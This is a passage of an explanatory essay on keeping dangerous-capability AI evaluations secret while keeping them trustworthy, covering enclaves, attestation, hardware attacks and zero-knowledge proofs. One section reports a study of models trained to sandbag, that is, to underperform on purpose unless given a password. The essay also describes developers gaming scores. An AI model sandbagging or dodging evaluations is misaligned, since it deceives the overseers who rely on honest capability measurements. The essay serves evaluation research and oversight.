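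Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code from the other, as long as those parts use only functions on a list that both sides accept. The idea is that even a secret program consists of simple operations that aren't secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. The list can include functions like that, but not one that opens a network connection. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the list, and the enclave passes the result to the other side along with the readable code. The evaluator can then approve code it has not fully read, knowing that the hidden parts have no way to send its questions anywhere.

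The list of permitted operations stops hidden code from leaking the questions, but it doesn't show that the score is accurate. A developer could use only permitted arithmetic to make the model refuse more often than the public version does, and the evaluator might not notice.

The agreed result is another possible leak, because it is allowed to leave the enclave and an evaluator's hidden code could disguise part of the weights as a result. A single total from 0 to 300 can carry only about eight bits, a tiny fraction of a model's size, while a file with 3,000 written answers could carry millions. A developer therefore has its own reason to prefer that only totals leave, which is also the safest choice for a hazardous test.

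### The Gemini trial

Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluations of a leading developer's proprietary model on 27 August 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described as the fastest and cheapest of its 2.5 family and had made generally available more than a year earlier. Five organisations took part:

| Organisation | Role |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Supplied the weights and the code that runs the model |
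| AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI audits | Ran the first evaluation and graded it |
| MLCommons, an industry body that makes benchmarks | Supplied the prompts for AVERI's run |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Ran a second evaluation with its own prompts |
| OpenMined | Supplied PySyft, the software that handles submissions and approvals |

MLCommons took its prompts from the reserve set of its safety benchmark, AILuminate. No model had processed these prompts, and the suppliers had written them under strict confidentiality agreements. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute used prompts meant to elicit harmful content relevant to Singapore.

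The enclave ran on one rented machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, one party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch it off but has no other privilege. Both sides then request the attestation and check it. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can first upload a fake version of its model or test for the other to practise on. If they use a standard interface, they only have to name it.

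Next, each side uploads its code and secret files. Each reviews the other's code and sends its approval. The enclave runs the code only after it receives both approvals, then releases the result to whichever side the two have chosen. In this trial, Google's software streamed the weights into the enclave, where the model answered the prompts.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing time at less than 5%, but they take this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and don't report a measurement from the trial. They say the main obstacle was the human work of legal agreements and code review.

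The paper's description of the grading doesn't match its diagram of the method. In the diagram, the enclave sends the evaluator only aggregate metrics, meaning scores for the whole test. In the text, AVERI decrypted the outputs and its staff evaluated them. The diagram presumably shows the general design, while the text describes what happened in this experiment. The difference matters for hazardous questions because the general design doesn't require anyone to read the model's answers, but in the experiment the evaluator's staff read them.

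According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Google and its partners did not publish a score or the number of prompts. The public therefore knows that the procedure worked at least twice but has learned nothing about the model's safety. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

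### What AVERI still had to take on trust

Isaac and colleagues say the technology can "cryptographically verify" the privacy of both sides' data. The technical report supports a weaker claim, since it acknowledges several gaps.

First, some of the code went into the enclave without being inspected or checked against the list. Trask and colleagues had wanted to run the model using only functions from public libraries, so that every hidden part could be checked this way, but replacing Google's proprietary functions was too much work for the project. Google told AVERI about the unchecked code, and AVERI accepted it. Checking the code against the list was meant to show that the developer's code couldn't copy the prompts, so for the unchecked part AVERI had to rely on Google's assurance.

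Outsiders also couldn't fully verify the operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and an external party has validated the build process. But each build requires private signing keys, so nobody without those keys can reproduce it. An evaluator can confirm that the machine ran the version Google published, but can't independently confirm that this version was built from the public source code.

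Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, which Trask and colleagues say increases the trust placed in Google. This also weakens their main argument for enclaves, which is that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to cheat a customer. Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, and it controlled the attestation services, so it might have been able to cheat without Intel's help.

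None of this suggests that Google read the prompts. The trial protected well against accidental contamination, since the prompts never appeared in the ordinary logs from which someone might later collect training data. For a test of weapons knowledge, an evaluator would want better protection against deliberate copying. It could get some of that by renting the machine from a company other than the developer and having someone else verify the attestation.

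The remaining problem is scale, because the trial used one GPU, whereas leading models are too large for a single machine and run on many linked ones. Testing them this way requires encrypting every connection between the machines and keeping the software from revealing the model's design to the evaluator. Trask and colleagues say their next goal is to test models of this size.

### The rehearsal with GPT-2

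OpenMined had tried much the same procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used no secret material. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, replaced the institute's questions.

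The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an AMD processor and an H100. Anthropic and the institute each set up a server with its real file and an invented one in the same format. A researcher wrote the test program using the invented files. Both organisations reviewed and signed the program, checked the enclave and sent in the real files. Only the researcher who started the run received the results, and the enclave then shut down.

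The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds from writing the program to receiving the results, with everybody on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People accounted for the other 96% or so, even though they were approving just five questions for a model whose design was already public. With real secrets, lawyers and security staff would have much more to discuss. The technical report on the Gemini trial, two years later, describes the same bottleneck.

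Participants in the call said they had seen too much technical detail and wanted something like the padlock that a browser shows for a secure website. This would be convenient, but it would only be trustworthy if someone competent had done the checks behind it, so an evaluator with a hazardous key should want to know who did them.

The two trials differ mainly in what the participants risked. In 2024, a mistake would have exposed only a publicly downloadable model and public questions. In 2026, Google supplied weights it wanted to protect, and MLCommons supplied prompts that would have lost much of their value if leaked. The 2024 trial also left the model's design visible to the other side, which Anthropic could hardly have accepted for one of its own models.

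### Attestable Audits and the cost of an enclave

The Gemini trial showed the participants which software had run, but it gave the public nothing to check. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also publishes evidence. The evaluator's program tests the model inside an enclave and produces a single overall result. The chip signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

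Later, the developer can serve the model to customers from another enclave, which checks the hash of the weights against the log and stops if it doesn't match. Each customer receives the model's reply with a signed statement showing that the reply came from a model with that test result. This addresses a common worry about private tests, that the developer may test one model and sell another. It only works if the developer agrees to serve customers from enclaves.

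Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B. These enclaves had little memory and couldn't include a GPU, so they compressed the model to four bits per parameter. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and harmful conversations. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on two machines without an enclave, and an uncompressed version on a GPU.

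| | Enclave, 4 cores | Smaller machine, 4 cores | Same machine, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave in use | Yes | No | No | No |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The paper's conclusion gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of running the model on a GPU, but the prices in the table give a ratio of about 48 ($5.80 divided by $0.12). The figure of 21.7 comes from dividing $2.61 by $0.12, which compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to the GPU. Using the enclave multiplies the processor's cost by another 2.2, which accounts for the difference.

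Most of that cost comes from the hardware, not from encryption. On four cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the smaller machine, but it cost more than twice as much because an enclave needs a larger machine, part of which is reserved for the host system. The rest of the difference comes from running a language model without a GPU.

For the harmless test of 300 questions with ten attempts each, answers of 100 tokens would total 300,000 tokens. The enclave would take about 45 hours to write them and the GPU about 25 minutes. The enclave would cost $17.40, a trivial amount next to the cost of writing the questions. The delay is a more serious problem, especially for the step-by-step plans in UK AISI's long-form tasks, because one plan of 3,000 tokens takes 27 minutes at 1.84 tokens a second.

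Compression lowered the model's score on general knowledge from 58.9%, for the full version on the GPU, to 51.4%. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a loss like that would make the model look safer than it is. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave compress the model itself and sign a statement linking the two versions, so that others can accept a test of the smaller one as a valid approximation. The statement proves where the compressed model came from, but not that the full model would get the same score.

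These limits are already out of date for many models. Schnabl and colleagues expected that an enclave with a GPU would reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but later measurements are much lower. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports on tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters. The model ran on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and was 6.7% slower with the protection switched on. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used, so an independent measurement would be more convincing. But the result suggests that one machine can already test a much larger model than the one in the Gemini trial.

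Pour Demain also wanted to copy out the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token, while it ran. These could help an evaluator see whether a model recognises that it is being tested or knows an answer that it doesn't give. When activations were being copied, the protection made GLM-5.1 about 33% slower.

The reason is that an enclave encrypts the data passing between the processor and the GPU, which slows that traffic but hardly affects the GPU's own calculations. Normally, the processor sends the GPU one instruction per token to replay a recorded sequence of operations. The tool for copying activations can't work with a recording, so the processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions, and encryption delays each one. A version that used recordings for the parts of the model nobody is examining should be faster. In any case, a third more running time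 is a minor drawback if it persuades a developer to allow this kind of access.

### Attacks on the hardware

Trask and colleagues acknowledge in the technical report that the whole chain of trust would break if the secret numbers inside the chip leaked or the manufacturer mishandled its certification keys. Anyone with such a key could sign a report identifying an ordinary computer as a genuine enclave running the expected software. The evaluator's check would succeed, and the attacker would receive the questions.

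Researchers have found many weaknesses in enclaves, and attackers can exploit some of them with software alone. Schnabl and colleagues cite one attack that infers information from changes in the encrypted data and another that interrupts a protected program at carefully chosen moments. Manufacturers can often fix such faults with an update, and an evaluator can then reject any machine whose attestation shows the old version.

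Attacks by someone with physical access to the machine are harder to fix. BadRAM, which researchers presented in May 2025, made a memory module report a false size. The processor then treated one place in memory as two, which let an attacker bypass the protection of AMD's enclaves. AMD responded with a firmware update that checks the memory when the computer starts. Later that year, some of the same researchers announced Battering RAM, which gets past such checks by using a cheap device on the memory module that interferes only after the computer has started.

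In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on recent servers. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so repeats reveal patterns in the data. The researchers used these patterns to recover attestation keys from Intel machines, and they showed that forged attestations could undermine the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs.

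Intel and AMD responded to that autumn's attacks by saying that their enclaves are not designed to withstand this kind of physical access to the memory. That position is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers or a dishonest administrator at a keyboard, but much less reassuring in a test where the developer owns the data centre. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the manufacturer to read a customer's data, but a provider with the right device and access to its own machines might be able to do it alone. Schnabl and colleagues also relied on memory encryption to stop physical attackers, which now looks too optimistic.

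An evaluator can reduce the risk by choosing a data centre that neither side owns, with locked cabinets, cameras and records of who opened what. The precautions for a supervised room on the developer's premises would help here too, but they would have to be very good if the attacker might be a government. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that hardware for overseeing AI will need robust protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

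Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test in enclaves from different manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the score more trustworthy, because an attacker would have to break several kinds of chip to falsify all the results. But each enclave receives a copy of the questions and the weights, so breaking one chip is enough to leak them. For a hazardous answer key, one well-guarded machine is probably better than several.

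The enclave destroys its memory key when it stops, so a fault that somebody discovers after the test ends shouldn't expose the test. The danger is an attacker who knows about a fault while the test is running.

### Keeping the answers from the evaluator too

Even if the hardware works perfectly, an enclave like the one in the Gemini trial hides the test items only from the developer. The evaluator has the questions and whatever it needs for grading, and AVERI's staff also read the model's outputs. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, only the overall result leaves the enclave, so nobody has to read the outputs, but the evaluator still holds the questions and the answer key.

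Attestation could close this gap, because anyone, including the experts who write the questions, can check an enclave and send data to it. The evaluator would supply the test program, and the experts and the developer would approve it. Each expert would then check the attestation, encrypt their questions and answers with the enclave's public key, and send them directly to the enclave. The enclave would run the questions on the model, grade the replies, and release only the total score.

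| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who can read the answer key | Who can read the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enclave returns the outputs, as in AVERI's run | The evaluator and whoever wrote them | The evaluator, if there is a key | The evaluator |
| The enclave returns only a total | The evaluator and whoever wrote them | The evaluator and whoever wrote it | Nobody |
| The experts also send the items straight to the enclave | Each expert, for their own items | Each expert, for their own items | Nobody |

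The last arrangement has three advantages over a hashmark. A program inside the enclave can compare the experts' readable answers, so an item isn't discarded just because one expert wrote "aluminum" and another wrote "aluminium". The enclave can also grade a long answer against a rubric, which is impossible with a hash. And since the evaluator publishes no hashed answers, nobody can test guesses against them offline.

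A test in an enclave would still be awkward to run. The enclave loses its data when it stops, so the experts would have to send their items again for every test, or store an encrypted copy somewhere and protect the key. The evaluator would have to limit the number of runs, because comparing total scores across runs can reveal the answers to individual items. A formatting error could give a capable model a score of 5%, and no one could read the outputs to find out why. Harmless practice items would catch the most common errors, as they would in a test on the developer's premises.

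Rubrics again raise the problem of checking the grader. A second language model would have to fit in the same enclave and grade the answers unobserved. A grading model can be too lenient, as UK AISI's petunia task showed, and experts can detect this only by reading the answers. The evaluator could have the enclave encrypt a random sample of 50 graded answers so that only two approved experts could open it. This would still expose dangerous text, but only 50 answers to two people, rather than the complete file to the evaluator's whole staff.

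## Checking a result when the answers stay secret

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model scored 42% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and almost nobody may read the questions, the answer key or the model's outputs. The score could mislead in five ways:

- The evaluator tested a different model from the one on sale.
- The test gave the model too little time, poor tools or a bad prompt.
- The model underperformed on purpose.
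- The answer key contained mistakes.
- Somebody reported a false score.

If the test were public, outsiders could look for all of these problems by running it and reading the results. Each secrecy measure removes some of that evidence, so the evaluator has to find a substitute.

### A different model

A customer can check a published score by putting the same questions to the model on sale, but only if the questions are public. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a better model may cost more to run, which tempts a provider to advertise one model and serve another.

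A developer can also test many versions and choose which result to publish. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites evidence that companies tried up to 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous replies, and published only the best result. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer would gain by publishing the lowest score. The paper proposes that developers commit to a single version before anyone reveals the tasks. An evaluator can require this for a hazardous test too, because developers can commit with a hash of the weights, which discloses nothing about the questions. Attestation can then show that the committed version is the one that ran.

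The evaluator can also ask the model some harmless questions during the test and ask the public version the same questions later. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the model or its settings have changed. Similar results are weaker evidence that nothing changed, because a developer could remove a model's knowledge of viruses for the test without affecting what it knows about geography.

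### A weak test

Transcripts are the best evidence that a test was too weak. They show answers that stop mid-sentence, tools that crash and questions the model refuses. Releasing only a total score hides these problems.

Readers also need to know the test's settings, which an evaluator can publish without revealing any items. *FrontierMath*, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, most of them private. Under the instructions in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can use at most a million tokens per problem and must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system that solved 23 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, which was a record. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the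 system's work. But the system used its own tools and had no token limit, so its 48% isn't comparable with the scores of models that had one, and readers know about these differences only because the developers disclosed them.

An evaluator can check whether a test underestimates a model by giving the model more resources. Suppose a model scores 31% with 10,000 tokens per question, 41% with 100,000 and 42% with a million. More tokens would probably not help much. If the last score were 55%, the evaluator should try a larger limit before calling the model safe. The evaluator only has to release the three total scores, so the answers can stay secret. Evaluators should also test different versions of the prompt, since Cruz and Aji cite research in which just reordering the examples in a prompt changed the results considerably.

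### A model that fails on purpose

A model is sandbagging when it conceals what it can do. A dishonest developer could train a model to do this, or the model might learn it by accident, for example through a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal calculations. The team wrongly suspected all three honest models and missed one of the sandbaggers, so it judged only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it judged two correctly.

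Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct answer from the test, both sandbagging models performed at full strength. But honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had sandbagged. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a precaution before a test. They warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for other reasons. Both of their sandbagging models also came from the same Llama model.

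Hiding the outputs prevents evaluators from reading transcripts, but this may be a small loss, since transcripts misled the team in the experiment. The bigger problem is that the remedy requires permission to train the model and a correct answer in readable form. A hashed key contains no readable answers, and for a hazardous test, someone would have to put a dangerous answer into the training software. Harmless answers from a different test may not be enough, because Taylor and colleagues found that training on tests where a model was not sandbagging failed to restore its performance on tests where it was. An expert could write a less hazardous item on the same subject and in the same format, or send a real answer to an enclave that trains a temporary copy of the model, but the experiment doesn't show that either substitute would work.

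A total score can occasionally expose sandbagging without any of this. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, a model that guesses will average 25. A model that scores 10 or less almost certainly recognises many of the right answers and avoids them. This check would miss a model that aims for 25.

### Mistakes in the key

A private test has few readers, so mistakes in its key can go unnoticed for a long time. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, and Epoch AI has published only twelve of them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

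In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal. Google's system may therefore have solved some of the 25 problems it was marked as failing on the old version.

According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, the correction raised all scores and left the rankings mostly unchanged. Corrections can also change rankings. Cruz and Aji describe a cleaned version of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the cleaned version.

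In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a model's score usually matters more than its ranking. If a model answers 85% of the questions correctly but a tenth of the key is wrong, its score will be about 76.5%. That could put it below an 80% threshold it should have crossed.

Epoch AI could reread FrontierMath's problems and answers, but an evaluator who has only hashed answers can't read them without asking the experts to reveal them. Comparing the experts' hashes catches individual slips but not mistakes the experts share, so the evaluator needs further checks.

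One way to check a result without publishing the answers is an independent review of the key in a secure room. A reviewer from another organisation answers each item without seeing the key, then compares the two answers. This is better than asking whether the official answer looks right, because a wrong answer can look plausible. But the review is slow, since Epoch AI says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days.

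The reviewer can save time by starting with items where models from several developers give the same answer and it differs from the key. On these items, either the models share a mistake or the key is wrong. This works even with hashed answers, because identical answers produce identical hashes, so nobody else has to read the answers to find these items.

Control items show how reliable a reviewer is. Suppose the evaluator adds ten harmless items with deliberately wrong answers, and the reviewer catches eight. If the reviewer also finds 16 mistakes in the real items, the true number is probably about 20, since 16 is 80% of 20. The estimate assumes that real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones, but they may well be harder.

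Some tests need no answer key. Epoch AI's new collection of 68 mathematical conjectures uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. The formal statement of a problem can still be wrong. AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain. No comparable check exists for advice on a failed laboratory experiment, so someone has to judge it.

### A spot check of sealed items

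Rajore and colleagues name quality as one of the two main problems with keeping a benchmark private. The public can check part of the benchmark if the evaluator commits to the items in advance. Cruz and Aji suggest publishing a hash of the encrypted test so nobody can alter it unnoticed. For a spot check, the evaluator should publish a separate hash for each item.

Suppose a test has 200 items. Before the test, the evaluator adds a separate long random string to each question and its answer, hashes each result and publishes the 200 codes. The strings stay secret, so nobody can find a short answer by guessing, as they could with a hashmark. This secrecy also makes the codes useless for grading. After the test, a public lottery picks 20 items. The evaluator publishes their questions, answers and random strings, so anybody can check that they match the published codes and look for mistakes.

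If 20 of the 200 items are faulty, the chance that the lottery misses all of them is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (161/181) ≈ 0.11, or about 11%.

The check therefore has about an 89% chance of finding at least one faulty item. The table gives the chance of missing them all for other numbers, including FrontierMath's 42% error rate.

| Faulty items out of 200 | Open 10 | Open 20 | Open 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
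| 2 | 90% | 81% | 64% |
| 20 | 34% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 84 | 0.4% | less than 0.001% | practically zero |

A small sample can therefore expose a very bad key, but it can't show that a key is nearly perfect. The figures also hold only if readers recognise every faulty item they see, and FrontierMath's own experts missed some. Developers can train on the opened items, so the evaluator has to retire them.

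Hazardous items can't go into the public lottery, because opening one would publish the dangerous answer. Suppose 50 of the 200 items are too hazardous to open. If all 20 mistakes are among them, the public can open the other 150 and find nothing wrong. The mistakes could easily fall there, since few specialists can check the most sensitive answers. The evaluator should say which items can't be opened when it publishes the codes. Otherwise, it could call an embarrassing item hazardous after the lottery picks it.

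A cleared reviewer, who has legal permission to read the material, can check the other 50. In a secure room, the reviewer confirms that the items match the published codes, answers them independently and reports how many are faulty. If five of the 50 were faulty, a random sample of 20 would miss all five about 7% of the time, so reviewing all 50 makes sense if time allows. The public has to trust the reviewer's judgement. But if the test program checks the same codes, the evaluator can't show the reviewer a better set of items than the model received.

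Cruz and Aji would publish the whole test and its grading code after the event, so that anyone could reproduce the results. This is a good rule for harmless tests, which need to stay secret only until developers have submitted their models. For a hazardous test, the reviewer's report has to replace publication.

### Proving a claim without revealing the answer

People would normally expose a false report by running the test again or regrading the outputs. An outsider who can't see the questions, key or outputs can do neither. A zero-knowledge proof can convince an outsider that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs.

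For example, suppose a woman has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Her colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

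The same can be done with numbers. Suppose the problem is to find the power of 3 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. The answer is 7, and the woman can prove that she knows it in four steps:

1. She picks a random secret number, 4, and computes 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12. She sends her friend the 12.
2. He picks a random number, 5, and sends it to her.
3. She computes 4 + 5 × 7 = 39. Exponents wrap round at 11, as in the oblivious hashing example, so she sends the remainder, 6.
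4. He computes 3⁶ = 729, which leaves 16, and 12 × 2⁵ = 384, which also leaves 16. The match confirms her claim.

If she didn't know the answer, she could have prepared for only one of the eleven numbers her friend might send. He can't work out the 7 from the 6 because he doesn't know the secret 4. As with oblivious hashing, real systems use much larger numbers.

This puzzle is a discrete logarithm problem, one of two kinds of problem in P4Bench, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. In the other kind, Boolean satisfiability, the model has to label each statement in a list true or false so that a set of conditions is met. The problems are public, and developers submit proofs that their models' answers are correct. Anyone can check these proofs without learning the answers. The proofs are zk-SNARKs, a short kind of zero-knowledge proof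 that doesn't require the prover and checker to exchange messages. Zhao and colleagues report that P4Bench distinguished well between leading models and that making and checking the proofs was practical.

The proofs show that the developer has a correct answer, but not that its model found it. An ordinary program or a person might have solved the problem instead. The proofs also cover only successes. That is enough when developers want high scores, but a developer that wants its model to look safe can leave out some correct answers.

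P4Bench also depends on problems whose proposed answers are easy to test. By contrast, nobody can confirm by calculation alone that thirty minutes is the right time to chill croissant dough. A proof could show that a model's answer to such a question matched a hidden key, but the key might be wrong.

### Proving a whole test run

South and colleagues had already shown how to prove which model produced an answer. The developer converts the model's calculations into a very large set of equations. It then proves that it knows weights that satisfy the equations, have a particular hash, and produce the stated output from the stated input. Another proof can combine the results and reveal only the total score.

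The same method can reveal whether the developer later switched models. An auditor picks some of the public model's replies at random and asks the developer to prove that the tested weights produced them. If one reply in ten came from another model, an auditor who checked 30 replies would miss the switch only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

These proofs were extremely slow to make in 2024. The largest language model that South and colleagues tried was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, thousands of times smaller than a modest chatbot. Each proof took about 46 minutes to make and covered a single token. Making it required a 219-gigabyte file, but checking it took under three seconds.

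Later systems are much faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved complete answers from GPT-2 at about 174 tokens per minute and from Google's Gemma 3 at about 86, and each proof took at most 3.7 seconds to check. The start-up Attestable claims 53 tokens per second on one GPU with Gemma 4 31B, a larger model. But *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of the claim by the consultancy noze, notes that Attestable calls the results "alpha", does not name its proof system and, as of 12 August 2026, had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the measurement.

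At the reported speeds, proving the 300,000 tokens of the 300-question test from the enclave example would take:

| Source | Model | Time for 300,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 26 years |
| Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 | 29 hours |
| Gailly and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 58 hours |
| Attestable's claim, as noze reports it | Gemma 4 31B | 1.6 hours |

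The hardware differs, so the table doesn't measure progress precisely. Gailly and colleagues could also speed up their system to 1,855 tokens per minute by using several machines. Leading models are far larger than any in the table and may write thousands of tokens before they answer. If a second language model grades the answers against a rubric, the proof has to cover the grading too.

The developer needs the questions in readable form to make such a proof, so the method hides them from the public but not from the developer. An enclave could hide them from both, but then the two sides would have to trust the hardware again.

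Even a perfect proof shows only that the computation was done correctly. If the key wrongly gives aluminium's melting point as 560 °C, the proof will confirm that the right answer scored zero. When a model sandbags, the proof shows that its wrong answers came from its weights, but not that they were deliberate. South and colleagues acknowledge that results on a private benchmark are "information-free in a vacuum". They suggest also proving facts about the dataset, but an expert still has to judge whether its answers are scientifically correct.

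### Should benchmarks be public or private?

Researchers disagree about how much of even a harmless benchmark to publish. Supporters of full openness argue that hidden parts can conceal bias and favour companies with privileged access. They would deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. Supporters of full secrecy reply that models can memorise almost anything public, and that an accurate score matters more than one everybody can reproduce.

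Old questions can mislead evaluators. Cruz and Aji report that some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on fresh problems similar to those in GSM8K. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) shows mathematically why this is hard to avoid. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers to questions it may have trained on can accurately estimate its general performance only if a small number of questions account for nearly all of its use. This may be true of a transit company's chatbot, because passengers keep asking what a monthly pass costs. Requests for help with an attack can take many forms, so the condition is unlikely to hold there, and evaluators need fresh questions or some further way to query the model.

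Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose a compromise, which is to keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. The content is the questions, answer key and scoring rules, and the design is what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

The SAT, an American college admission test, works much like this. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. NIST, which tests face recognition software, also keeps its test images from the companies, often even after the test, and publishes its methods and detailed results, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Truong and colleagues add that AI tests need stricter secrecy than exams for people, because developers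 can log the questions.

The compromise is the right starting point for hazardous material, since it lets outsiders examine how a test works without reading the answers. But it doesn't fully apply to such material, for several reasons.

Parts of the test's design may also be hazardous. An evaluator can say that a test covers laboratory troubleshooting, but a list of the exact steps it measures might show an attacker which steps matter most. The cleared reviewer should see the full list, and the public should see a more general one.

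Evaluators also have a harder time getting good evidence that the test measures the right thing. The College Board can compare test scores with students' grades a few years later, but nobody can ethically check a bioweapons test by seeing who succeeds in building a weapon. Evaluators can compare scores with performance on harmless laboratory tasks, though they still have to argue that those tasks resemble the dangerous ones.

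Truong and colleagues also recommend replacing private questions regularly, because secrecy alone doesn't prevent contamination. But for every new hazardous question, someone has to write and protect another dangerous answer. An evaluator might therefore replace harmless and mildly sensitive questions often, and reserve the most hazardous ones for a few tests under the strictest conditions.

Disclosing who paid for a test and who can read its key carries much less risk than publishing the key. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), had access to nearly all the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI held back. This arrangement became controversial after OpenAI announced o3's result on the benchmark. The two organisations then said that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. Epoch AI now discloses the funding and access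 on the benchmark's page. An evaluator with a hazardous key could do the same before publishing a score.
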